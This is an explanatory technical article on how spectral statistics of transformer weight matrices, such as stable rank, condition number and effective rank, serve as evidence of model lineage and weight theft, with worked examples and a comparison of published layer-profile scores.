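# Spectral statistics of neural network weights as evidence of model provenance and theft

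## What it means for one model to descend from another

A neural network consists largely of numbers called weights. Training starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the network does its task well. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment. When one developer accuses another of passing off a copied model as its own, an examiner with both models' checkpoints has to answer the fairly narrow question of whether one inherited weights from the other.

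Spectral statistics are one way to examine whether one model descends from another. They are summary numbers that the examiner calculates from the weights alone, without running either model. The reference model is the original in the accusation, and the suspect model is the alleged copy. Two models have weight ancestry if one inherits weights from the other, or if both inherit them from a common source. Two models are independent if they started from separate random weights, whatever else they have in common. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) frames the examiner's question as a statistical test of whether two models started from independent random weights. The test is possible because models have billions of weights with random starting values, so two separate training runs practically never arrive at the same numbers, even on the same data.

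### The matrices inside a transformer

The language models at issue are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers called a vector. In LLaMA-2-7B, a model from Meta that provenance researchers often use as a test case, each of these vectors has 4,096 entries. A weight matrix is a rectangular grid of weights. Multiplying a vector by the matrix gives a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones.

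The vector for each token passes through a stack of blocks, whose layers add their outputs to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through some of its matrices and writes back through another.

A block has two layers. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Its query and key matrices together determine how much each token draws on the others, its value matrix determines what information is moved, and its output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. In the simplified transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyse, the query and key matrices act only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. Someone could therefore change both matrices in a pair without changing their product or the model's behaviour, which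 makes it harder to compare models one matrix at a time.

The feed-forward layer processes each token separately. An up matrix and a gate matrix each turn the token's vector into a longer one, with 11,008 entries in LLaMA-2-7B. The model applies a fixed nonlinear function to the gate matrix's output, then multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry. A down matrix reduces the product to 4,096 entries, and the block adds the result to the residual stream. Older models such as GPT-2 have no gate matrix.

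Transformers also have normalisation steps. Each step brings the vector to a standard size, then multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, called a normalisation scale. According to Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, most models since the first GPT normalise before each layer, but OLMo 2 normalises afterwards and Gemma 3 does both.

That makes seven large matrices per block, the same seven that Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compare in *Who Built This Model?*. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 blocks, so it has 224 of these matrices. Many newer models let several attention heads (parallel units within the attention layer) share one set of keys and values, which shrinks the key and value matrices. Others replace the feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Raschka gives the example of DeepSeek V3, which has 256 experts in each such layer,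 each with its own feed-forward matrices.

### Singular values

A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, or sometimes a line segment or a single point. Half the length of the ellipse's long axis is the first singular value, and half the length of its short axis is the second. Singular values are thus the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its perpendicular principal directions.

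In *We Recommend a Singular Value Decomposition*, Austin (2009) works through the example of a shear, which pushes a square sideways into a parallelogram. The shear's singular values are the golden ratio and its reciprocal, roughly 1.618 and 0.618. Although it is hard to see by eye, a shear therefore stretches the plane in one direction and shrinks it in the perpendicular direction.

The same holds in higher dimensions, with a sphere in place of the circle. The up matrix in one block of LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 singular values. The full list, from largest to smallest, is the matrix's spectrum. Statistics such as stable rank and condition number each summarize the spectrum in a single number.

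Any matrix M can be factored as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, V holds the perpendicular directions that the matrix stretches, and U holds the directions in which they end up. The spectrum contains only the singular values. Rotating a matrix changes U or V but not Σ, so someone who copies a matrix and rotates it does not change its spectrum. However, unrelated matrices can also have identical spectra, so a match between spectra is weaker evidence of descent than a match between the weights themselves.

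### How models derive from one another

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific body of data. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) emphasises that the process runs in one direction only, because the child starts from the parent's weights. Continued pretraining is the same operation with much more new text. Meta made Code Llama, its programming model, from LLaMA-2 in this way.

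With a low-rank adapter, the developer leaves the parent's matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to them, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 adjustable numbers, while the matrix itself has nearly 17 million. The developer can distribute the correction as a separate file or add it to the parent's weights.

Other derivations need no training. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging, so the child has more than one parent. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) therefore treats a merge as partial lineage. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually the smallest. Quantization rounds the weights to a coarser set of values, such as 256 values for 8-bit quantization, so the model takes up less memory.

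Most derivation happens openly. Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, lets uploaders name a base model and say whether theirs is a fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge of it (*Model Cards*). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such records to draw family trees across 1.86 million models. One tree starts with an IBM Granite language model and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the Granite model's eighteen direct children, five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantizations. In a sample of the most downloaded models, quantized versions rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

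In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The student inherits the teacher's weights if it started as a copy of the teacher, but that is because of the copying and not the distillation. If it started from its own random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's, although from the outside it can look derived from the teacher. Independent training on a similar recipe also passes on no weights. OpenLLaMA-7B, Amber and Baichuan-7B have the same number of layers and the same matrix sizes as LLaMA-2-7B, but their developers trained them from scratch, and Thakur and Khoury class them as unrelated to it.

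### Behaviour, recipe, ancestry and theft

Accusations of copying tend to run together four things that an examiner has to keep apart.

Two models can give similar outputs even when neither one's weights came from the other. Thakur and Khoury trained small GPT-2-style models on simple stories and then distilled students from them. The students agreed with their teachers on the most likely next token 79% of the time, only 1.4 points more often than independently trained models did, so this was a weak test of close mimicry. They got about 0.002 on a lineage score that is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for independent ones. The conclusion doesn't depend much on how closely the students mimicked their teachers, because a student that starts from fresh weights inherits none of its teacher's weights.

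Similar recipes are especially problematic for spectral statistics. Chen and colleagues plotted the singular values of matrices from the middle layers of two models in the same series, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the leading values decreased along closely matching curves. The curves for LLaMA-3.1-8B, from a different family, were clearly different. The two Qwen models differ in size, so neither can be a plain copy of the other, but according to Chen and colleagues, such pairs share an architecture and a training pipeline. An examiner who finds similar spectra therefore has to consider whether a common recipe explains them.

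Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-2-7B, is a straightforward case of weight ancestry. It scores 0.996 against its parent on Thakur and Khoury's measure, while seven independent models of the same architecture all score within 0.0004 of zero. Most scores of this kind are the same whichever model comes first, so, as *Witness Overlap* (2026) points out, they can show that two models are related but not which is the parent. The two may also be siblings with a common ancestor that neither developer has mentioned.

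Whether a model was stolen depends on the law and on how the weights were obtained. If an employee copied an unreleased checkpoint from a company's servers, fine-tuned it lightly and published it under a new name, a comparison of weights could give the same result as it does for Vicuna, whose developers built on a model that Meta had released. Many cases fall in between, where someone obtains a model properly and then breaks the terms of its licence. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, sometimes departing from the parent's terms.

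### Hashes, watermarks and behavioural tests

An honest label naming a model's parent would settle many cases without any statistics, but models often lack one. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named their parent and that over half had no model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models in a larger snapshot. Because uploaders write the cards themselves, someone hiding a copy would presumably leave the parent out.

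A file hash is a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. Matching hashes are excellent evidence that two files are identical. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so someone who copies a model can defeat the check with one step of fine-tuning or by rounding the weights.

A watermark is a mark that the developer deliberately plants in a model's weights or in its responses to secret inputs. The developer has to add it before the model is released or stolen. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 review of watermarks for image classifiers, by Nils Lukas and colleagues, which found no scheme that reliably survived fine-tuning and pruning. In fingerprinting, as *FLIPS* (2026) uses the term, the analyst instead looks for identifying patterns that the model already has. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, counting planted marks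 as "invasive" fingerprints and naturally occurring patterns as "intrinsic" ones, so spectral statistics are intrinsic fingerprints.

Behavioural tests question the suspect model and compare its answers with those of the reference model. They work without access to the weights, a great advantage when a model is available only through a paid interface, but they mostly measure resemblance. Outputs are also more random and less stable than weights, which is why, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), behavioural tests have proved less reliable than tests on weights. *Stemma* (2026) reports that the signals can shift when the operator changes the prompting or deployment, or adapts the model further.

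Behaviour can still carry traces of descent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* cites earlier work showing that attack prompts optimised against a parent model work better on its fine-tuned children than prompts optimised against unrelated models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests for descent using the order of the training data. Developers shuffle this data at random, and a language model memorises the examples it saw late in training somewhat better than those it saw early. If a suspect model's outputs show traces of the random order used to train the reference model, the two models are very unlikely to be independent. The test can therefore distinguish descent from similarity, but it requires the accuser to have kept a record of the order.

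An examiner who has both checkpoints can work from the weights. The examiner first calculates the spectral statistics of each matrix and compares the two models layer by layer, then allows for changes made to disguise a copy and for any training or compression after the copying. To know whether a similarity score is high, the examiner also needs scores from pairs of models that are certainly independent, which give an estimate of how often a false match would occur. The last step is to judge what a match proves about theft, which requires evidence from outside the weights.

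## Calculating stable rank, condition number and related statistics

An examiner can summarise a matrix's spectrum with any of five common statistics: spectral energy, stable rank, condition number, effective rank and the power-law exponent. Each discards most of the spectrum, so a match between two models is informative only if the examiner knows what the statistic leaves out and what value an unrelated matrix would have.

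### The five statistics

An m-by-n matrix has r singular values, where r is the smaller of m and n. By convention, σ₁ is the largest and σᵣ the smallest. A matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 can illustrate each calculation.

Spectral energy is the sum of the squared singular values, σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ². In the example it is 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. Some authors, including Chen and colleagues in their lineage score, use its square root, here 4.58. Spectral energy also equals the sum of the squared weights, so a program can calculate it without finding any singular values. It measures only how large the weights are overall. Shuffling a matrix's weights into random positions would destroy what the model had learned but leave the spectral energy unchanged.

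Stable rank is the spectral energy divided by the square of the largest singular value:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

The example gives 21/16, or about 1.31. Stable rank is a rough count of the directions that are about as strong as the strongest one. It is 1 when only one singular value is above zero, and reaches its maximum when all are equal (Xu, 2026, *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*). It depends only on the sum of the squared singular values and the largest value, so singular values of 4, √5 and 0 also give 21/16. If one value is far larger than the others, stable rank stays near 1 even if the model uses many other directions. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) prefers effective rank for this reason.

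The condition number is σ₁/σᵣ, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 4 in the example. It doesn't depend on the values in between, so matrices with singular values 4, 4, 1 and 4, 1, 1 have the same condition number. It is also very sensitive to the smallest value. If the 1 in the example became 0.001, the condition number would rise from 4 to 4,000, while stable rank would only fall from 1.31 to 1.25.

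The first step in calculating effective rank is to divide each singular value by the sum of them all. In the example the sum is 7, so the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The entropy of these shares, −Σ q ln q, measures how evenly they are spread, and here it is 0.956. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, about 2.60. Like stable rank, it runs from 1 to r, but it is about twice as high in the example because weak directions count for much more. This makes it less dependent on a single large value, though in a real matrix the many weak directions can outweigh the few strong ones. Papers also differ in which singular values they include. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only the 128 largest in its main experiments, so its effective ranks cannot exceed 128 and are not comparable with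 those calculated from a full spectrum.

The power-law exponent describes how quickly large values become rare. It uses the squared singular values, written λ, which are 16, 4 and 1 in the example. In many trained matrices, the density of these values above some cut-off is roughly proportional to λ^(−α). A small exponent α means a heavy tail, in which a few values are far larger than the rest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, estimate α with a formula called the Hill estimator:

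α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀)

The sum runs over the k largest values, and λ₀ is the next value below them. With k = 1 the example gives 1 + 1/ln(16/4) = 1.72. With k = 2 it gives 1 + 2/(ln 16 + ln 4) = 1.48. Three values are far too few for a real estimate, but the example shows that the exponent depends on the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues set k to half the number of values. Apart from λ₀, values below the cut-off don't affect the exponent. The exponent can also be misleading if the tail isn't a power law, and *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) gives an alternative form in which the tail eventually drops off faster.

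Multiplying every weight in the example by 10 gives singular values of 40, 20 and 10. Spectral energy rises a hundredfold, from 21 to 2,100. The other four statistics don't change, because they depend only on ratios between singular values. Rotating the matrix doesn't change its singular values, so all five statistics stay the same.

### What untrained matrices score

The statistics of a matrix that still has its random starting weights are almost entirely predictable from its shape.

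Suppose that the weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. An m-by-n matrix has mn weights, so its spectral energy is close to mns². Random matrix theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with the spectra of large random matrices, puts the largest singular value close to s(√m + √n). Squaring this and dividing it into the spectral energy gives

stable rank ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²

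The standard deviation cancels out, so the scale of the starting weights doesn't affect the stable rank. A random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024. A random 4,096-by-11,008 matrix, the shape of the feed-forward matrices in LLaMA-2-7B, has a stable rank of about 1,580. Altaf (2026) checked the formula on random initialisations of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. As a fraction of r, the stable ranks matched the formula to within 0.01 for every matrix shape in the model.

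The condition number is also predictable if one side of the matrix is clearly longer than the other. The smallest singular value is then close to s(√n − √m), where n is the longer side, so the condition number is close to (√n + √m)/(√n − √m). For a 4,096-by-11,008 matrix, this is about 4.1. The formula fails for a square matrix because it divides by zero. The smallest singular value of a random square matrix is tiny but not zero, so the condition number of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is usually in the thousands or tens of thousands, and it varies widely from one random draw to the next.

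Spectral energy depends on s, the standard deviation of the initial weights, but developers often choose the same value. At the common setting of 0.02, every 4,096-by-4,096 matrix starts with a spectral energy of about 6,711.

Two developers working independently will therefore get matching statistics before training if they use the same architecture. A match between values close to these baselines is not evidence that one model descends from the other. The baseline also varies with matrix shape. For stable rank in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it ranges from 0.25r to 0.53r, so a difference between two matrices of different shapes might reflect only their shapes.

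### How training changes the spectrum

Training strengthens a few directions much more than the rest. Altaf compared the trained attention and feed-forward matrices of two small models with random matrices of the same shapes. In the table, stable rank and effective rank are fractions of r, averaged over all the matrices. The last row is the largest singular value's share of the spectral energy.

| | Qwen2.5-0.5B, random | Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | SmolLM2-360M, random | SmolLM2-360M, trained |
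|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.436 | 0.178 | 0.354 | 0.140 |
| Effective rank | 0.928 | 0.846 | 0.908 | 0.841 |
| Energy in the top direction | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

In both models, stable rank is about 60% below the baseline, while effective rank is less than 10% below it. The two models come from different developers, but their average effective ranks are 0.846 and 0.841 of the maximum. Altaf cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues that found averages of about 85% in models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. An examiner who found that two models both had an average effective rank of 85% would therefore learn almost nothing about whether one came from the other.

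The best-known account of how training changes spectra is heavy-tailed self-regularization, which Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed in papers from 2019 to 2021. The squared singular values of a random matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a sharp upper edge. Martin and Mahoney found that well-trained networks depart from this distribution and often have a power-law tail. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes this change as a gradual phase transition. Martin and Mahoney attributed the tail to correlations that build up between weights during training, and used the tail's exponent to predict a model's quality without test data. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues used the exponent to trace model lineage, and matched 98.44% of 128 derived models to the correct one of eight base models.

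A heavy-tailed spectrum can arise without learning. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) compares several mechanisms that can produce power-law spectra. In one of them, the weights are drawn independently from a heavy-tailed distribution. Ordinary initialisation doesn't use such a distribution, so in language models the heavy tail is probably a result of training.

Zhang and colleagues tracked the exponent over a training run. It started high and nearly uniform across layers, apart from a difference between attention and feed-forward matrices that they attributed to shape. It then fell by different amounts at different depths, and the pattern across layers settled after about 16,000 training steps, so an independent model acquires most of its spectral character fairly early in training.

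The theory fits some matrices better than others. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (*Diffract*, 2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on between 20 billion and 400 billion tokens. A power-law tail was forming by 20 billion tokens. From 100 billion onwards, the spectra of individual attention heads developed outliers and several narrow peaks, which the theory does not predict. Feed-forward matrices stayed close to a power law, although the fit worsened with more training. A single exponent therefore describes the attention heads of a modern model poorly, because such a model has usually been trained on trillions of tokens.

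Researchers also disagree about what particular exponents mean. *SETOL* (2025), which Martin co-wrote, classes values between 2 and 6 as heavy-tailed, and *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) treats only values above 6 as random. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) associates anything above 4 with an under-trained, nearly random layer. Zhang and colleagues describe layers with larger exponents as over-trained, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the exponent starts high and falls. An examiner doesn't need to settle this, since a lineage comparison only tests whether two models have similar values, provided that the same estimator and cut-off are used for both.

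Choices in the training recipe can change these statistics substantially. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* compared models using standard normalisation layers with models using DyT, a function that limits the size of the values passing through the network. In a 64-million-parameter model trained on a million tokens, switching to DyT lowered the average exponent from 5.37 to 3.14. *Spectral Weight Decay* trained a 257-million-parameter LLaMA-style model with a penalty that favours concentrated spectra. The penalty cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss (error on held-out text) by only 1.10%. Two independent models could therefore have unusually similar statistics because their developers made the same uncommon choice.

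### Stable rank or condition number as the only evidence

No published study appears to have tested stable rank or condition number alone as a fingerprint of descent. The closest methods use other statistics and compare a series of values from the first layer to the last, rather than one value per model. For each layer's matrices, Zhang and colleagues use the power-law exponent, and Chen and colleagues use the square root of the spectral energy. He and colleagues use the effective rank of the gate matrices, averaged within eight groups of neighbouring layers. These results may not carry over to stable rank, which depends heavily on one singular value per matrix, or to condition number, which depends on two, because both could behave quite differently from an average over the whole spectrum.

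The closest thing to a test of stable rank came from a discrepancy in a public release. Altaf was studying how fine-tuning changes weights by subtracting a parent model's matrices from its child's and measuring the stable rank of the difference. One pair was the released base version of OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their difference had an average stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, which is typical of a real fine-tune, compared with 0.336 for random matrices. But the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00 across all 112 matrices. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical weights and near 0 for independent ones, so the two models did not even start from the same random weights.

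Altaf then found another public checkpoint, saved at the end of the base model's last stage of training before fine-tuning, that had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the fine-tuned version. The difference between that pair had a stable rank of 0.080. Stable rank was therefore almost the same for a real parent and an unrelated model, while a direct comparison of the weights immediately distinguished them. This was only one case, and it concerned the difference between two models rather than each model's own spectra, but it is a good reason not to treat a low stable rank as a sign of descent.

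### Extracting the statistics from a checkpoint

The examiner first has to decide which matrices to include, usually the seven large ones in each block. Altaf and *Spectral Weight Decay* both leave out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. The sizes of these two matrices depend on the vocabulary, which a developer can change, and a few directions can dominate either matrix. In the three-billion-parameter models of *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026), the output matrix has a stable rank of only about 15 to 20.

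Developers name matrices differently, so the examiner must work out which ones correspond. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool for checking the lineage of public models, maps every name to a common role such as "attention query" before comparing matrices. GPT-2 stores its matrices with rows and columns swapped relative to most newer models, but this doesn't change the singular values. If the suspect model comes as a low-rank adapter in a separate file, the examiner must first add the adapter's correction to the parent's weights.

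Quantized files need converting back to ordinary numbers before their spectra are calculated. They typically store small integers with a scale factor for each block of weights, so the spectrum of the raw integers would be meaningless. Bin Adil and Aamir handle GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, by converting each block with the reference code from llama.cpp, the software GGUF was designed for. Conversion restores the scale but not the precision lost in rounding. The loss can be small. A 4-bit version of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. The program that creates GGUF files also reorders the rows of the query and key matrices in Llama-style models. This doesn't change the singular values, but the examiner must reverse it before comparing individual weights.

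Some models store several matrices as one, most commonly by fusing the query, key and value weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) calculates effective rank on fused matrices, so its figures are not comparable with those for separate matrices. Three random 4,096-by-4,096 matrices each have a stable rank of about 1,024, but joined into one 4,096-by-12,288 matrix they have a stable rank of about 1,646. An examiner who forgot to split one model's matrices would see a difference that came entirely from the file layout. Cutting the fused matrix into three equal parts doesn't always recover the original three, because some models keep each attention head's query, key and value rows together, and in many newer models the key and value parts are smaller than the query part.

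For models with experts, Zhang and colleagues calculate the exponent for each expert's matrices and average the results within a layer.

The examiner can then calculate the singular values, preferably in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic even if the file uses 16-bit numbers. Stable rank requires only the sum of the squared weights and the largest singular value, which a program can find without calculating the others. The condition number also requires the smallest singular value, which is harder to find accurately. To save time and downloads, the fast mode of modelDNA estimates the leading singular values from a band of 192 rows in every fourth layer. Statistics from these bands can be used to compare two models that have gone through the same procedure, but they can't be compared with statistics from full matrices. For example, a 192 by 4,096 band of a random square matrix has a stable rank of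 about 130, while the full matrix has a stable rank of about 1,024.

Singular values close to zero are the least reliable, because most developers release weights in a 16-bit format called bf16. This format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a weight by up to about 0.4%. The rounding errors form a matrix, and by Weyl's inequality, adding it to the original weights cannot move any singular value by more than the error matrix's largest singular value. To set a rounding floor for fine-tuning updates, Altaf simulates the errors and finds their largest singular value. The same method works for a whole weight matrix. An examiner cannot reliably tell singular values below the floor from zero.

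In a random square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the smallest singular value is usually well below this floor, so its condition number after rounding is partly an artefact of the file format. LLaMA-2-7B has four square matrices in every block. If pruning has set a whole row of a square matrix to zero, the smallest singular value is exactly zero and the condition number is infinite. A reasonable approach is to fix the floor before looking at any results, apply it to both models and report how many singular values fall below it. Zero singular values don't affect stable rank, spectral energy or effective rank, but a program calculating effective rank can fail when it takes the logarithm of zero. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* avoids this by using only non-zero singular values, and He and colleagues add a tiny constant.

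A model's average for a statistic also depends on how its matrices are weighted. Altaf divides each statistic by r and gives every matrix equal weight. Xu weights each matrix by its parameter count, which Xu found worked best for predicting how well models withstand compression. *Spectral Weight Decay* weights each matrix by r. For the seven matrices in an untrained block of LLaMA-2-7B, a plain average of stable rank is about 1,262, and Xu's method gives about 1,396. It is safer to keep a separate value for each of the model's 224 matrices, along with the full spectra if there is room to store them.

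## Comparing two models layer by layer

An average over a whole model is a poor basis for comparison because unrelated models often have nearly the same average, as Altaf's two small models did for effective rank. Researchers therefore compare layer profiles, which list the value of one statistic for every layer in order, usually with a separate profile for each type of matrix. For LLaMA-2-7B, that makes seven profiles of 32 values each.

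The usual way to compare two profiles is Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two lists rise and fall together. If one four-layer model has values of 1, 3, 2 and 2, and another has values of 2, 2, 3 and 1, both average 2, but their correlation is 0. A third model with values of 10, 30, 20 and 20 has a correlation of 1 with the first, because correlation depends on the pattern of the values and not their size.

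Neighbouring layers tend to have similar spectral statistics, so 32 layers provide much less evidence than 32 independent measurements would. If a statistic rises with depth in most models, even two unrelated models will have highly correlated layer profiles. A correlation of 0.7 therefore means little until the examiner knows how strongly the profiles of unrelated models correlate.

### Standard deviation and spectral energy

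*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest profile. It calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which gives four profiles per model. It then standardizes each profile to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, correlates it with the other model's profile for the same type of matrix, and averages the four correlations. Standardizing makes the profiles easier to compare on a graph but doesn't affect the score, because Pearson correlation ignores shifts and scaling.

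The method leaves out biases and normalisation scales because someone who copies a model can easily change them. It also leaves out the feed-forward matrices, which a developer may alter directly when "upcycling" an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model.

If the models have different numbers of layers, Yoon and colleagues stretch the shorter profile by linear interpolation. For example, a three-layer profile of 2, 4 and 3 becomes a five-layer profile of 2, 3, 4, 3.5 and 3. This assumes that the statistic changes smoothly with depth and that layers at the same relative depth correspond. Bin Adil and Aamir also use standard-deviation profiles, as one of four signals in modelDNA, but compare them only between models with the same number of layers. As a result, their tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers because its developers expanded a 32-layer model. They accept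 such misses because they consider a false accusation worse.

Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found that most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. A score of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B led to a public dispute. As a check, Yoon and colleagues plotted the profiles of several acknowledged derivatives, including NVIDIA's fine-tune of LLaMA-3.1-70B, and found that the curves were almost the same as those of the parent models. They warn that the method may not work for models with fewer than a billion weights.

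Chen and colleagues designed a similar score, called Trace. It uses the square root of spectral energy instead of the standard deviation and covers all seven types of matrix. They interpolate each pair of profiles to the depth of the deeper model, calculate the Pearson correlation for each type of matrix, and average the seven results.

The two statistics are almost the same thing. Suppose that an m-by-n matrix has weights with mean μ and standard deviation s. Spectral energy is the sum of the squared weights, so

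√(spectral energy) = √(mn) × √(s² + μ²)

The mean weight is usually close to zero. Even if it were 5% of the standard deviation, it would change the result by only about 0.1%. The square root of spectral energy is therefore roughly s√(mn) for an m-by-n matrix whose weights have standard deviation s. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, it is about 81.9. Matrices of the same type, such as the query matrices, normally all have the same shape within a model, so √(mn) is the same for every layer and doesn't affect the correlation.

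One would therefore expect the two methods to agree, but Chen and colleagues ran both on the same models and got very different scores:

| Models | Relationship | Standard-deviation score | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | independent | 0.956 | 0.360 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | independent | 0.952 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | independent | 0.931 | 0.226 |
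| LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B | same series | 0.984 | 0.451 |
| Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B | same series | 0.566 | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | shared base | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The most likely explanation is that Trace includes the feed-forward matrices. The standard-deviation score averages 0.74 for independent models and 0.83 for models of different sizes from the same series, a difference of 0.09. For Trace, the averages are 0.31 and 0.65. If the attention matrices contribute the same correlations to both scores, the feed-forward correlations must average about −0.26 for independent models and 0.41 for models from the same series. This calculation is rough, partly because some of the models have no gate matrix, but it suggests that the feed-forward matrices account for most of the separation between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that power-law exponents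 differed more between independent models in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices. An examiner who leaves out the feed-forward matrices, as Yoon's method does, avoids relying on weights that upcycling may change, but loses much of the ability to tell unrelated models apart.

A difference in scale may also partly explain why the average of 0.74 for independent models is above the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Yoon and colleagues found for most pairs. Chen and colleagues describe the scores in their plots as normalised to run from 0 to 1, and none of the standard-deviation scores in their tables is below 0.48. They don't explain the normalisation, but a common method is to convert a correlation r to (1 + r)/2. If they did this, the original average would be 0.48, in the middle of Yoon's range. The feed-forward averages would be about 0.08 and 0.65, so those matrices would still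 separate the groups much better than the attention matrices. An examiner needs to check that two papers use the same scale before applying a threshold from one to scores from the other.

### How well Trace separates models

Chen and colleagues report testing more than 110 pairs of models. That count includes 57 distinct pairs, each of which they tested again after adding a little random noise to the weights. The distinct pairs comprise 27 independent pairs, ten same-series pairs and 20 shared-base pairs, in which one model is a further-trained version of the other.

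Trace separated the shared-base pairs perfectly from the rest. The lowest shared-base pair scored 0.997, and the highest same-series pair scored 0.930. The other two groups overlapped, with independent pairs ranging from 0.032 to 0.622 and same-series pairs from 0.451 to 0.930. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored higher than six of the ten same-series pairs.

AUROC summarises this kind of overlap. It is the probability that a random pair from the group that should score higher does score higher than a random pair from the other group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.850 for separating same-series from independent pairs with Trace, and 0.655 with the standard-deviation score. However, the scores they list for the unaltered pairs give 0.956 and 0.674. The noisy copies alone give 0.844 for Trace, so the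 published 0.850 may come mainly from those copies.

Adding noise to the weights barely changed the Trace score for most pairs, but the score fell from 0.617 to 0.029 for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, and from 0.868 to 0.426 for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001, compared with around 0.02 for typical weights, so it should have changed each matrix's spectral energy by far less than 1%. A calculation error seems more likely than a real effect, so the scores for the unaltered models are probably the better guide.

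### Effective rank in eight depth groups

The method of He and colleagues uses only the gate matrices, so they call the fingerprint GATE. They calculate the effective rank of each layer's gate matrix from its 128 largest singular values. They then divide the layers into eight consecutive groups of about equal size and average the effective ranks within each group. A 32-layer model has four layers per group, and a 48-layer model has six. This reduces every model to eight numbers whatever its depth, so no interpolation is necessary.

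The similarity score is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which researchers more often use to compare large tables of a network's internal activity. For two tables X and Y whose columns each have mean zero,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here each table is a single column of eight numbers, so XᵀY is just Σxᵢyᵢ, and the formula becomes

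CKA = (Σxᵢyᵢ)² / (Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

This is the square of the Pearson correlation, as He and colleagues themselves point out.

Squaring gives a perfect score to two profiles that are mirror images. Profiles of 1, 3, 2, 2 and 3, 1, 2, 2 have a correlation of −1 but a CKA of 1. This seems to be a minor problem in practice. In a larger set of 120 pairs, 23 had negative correlations, but none was as low as −0.9. Squaring also makes weak correlations look weaker, turning 0.4 into 0.16, so a GATE score is not comparable with a Trace score.

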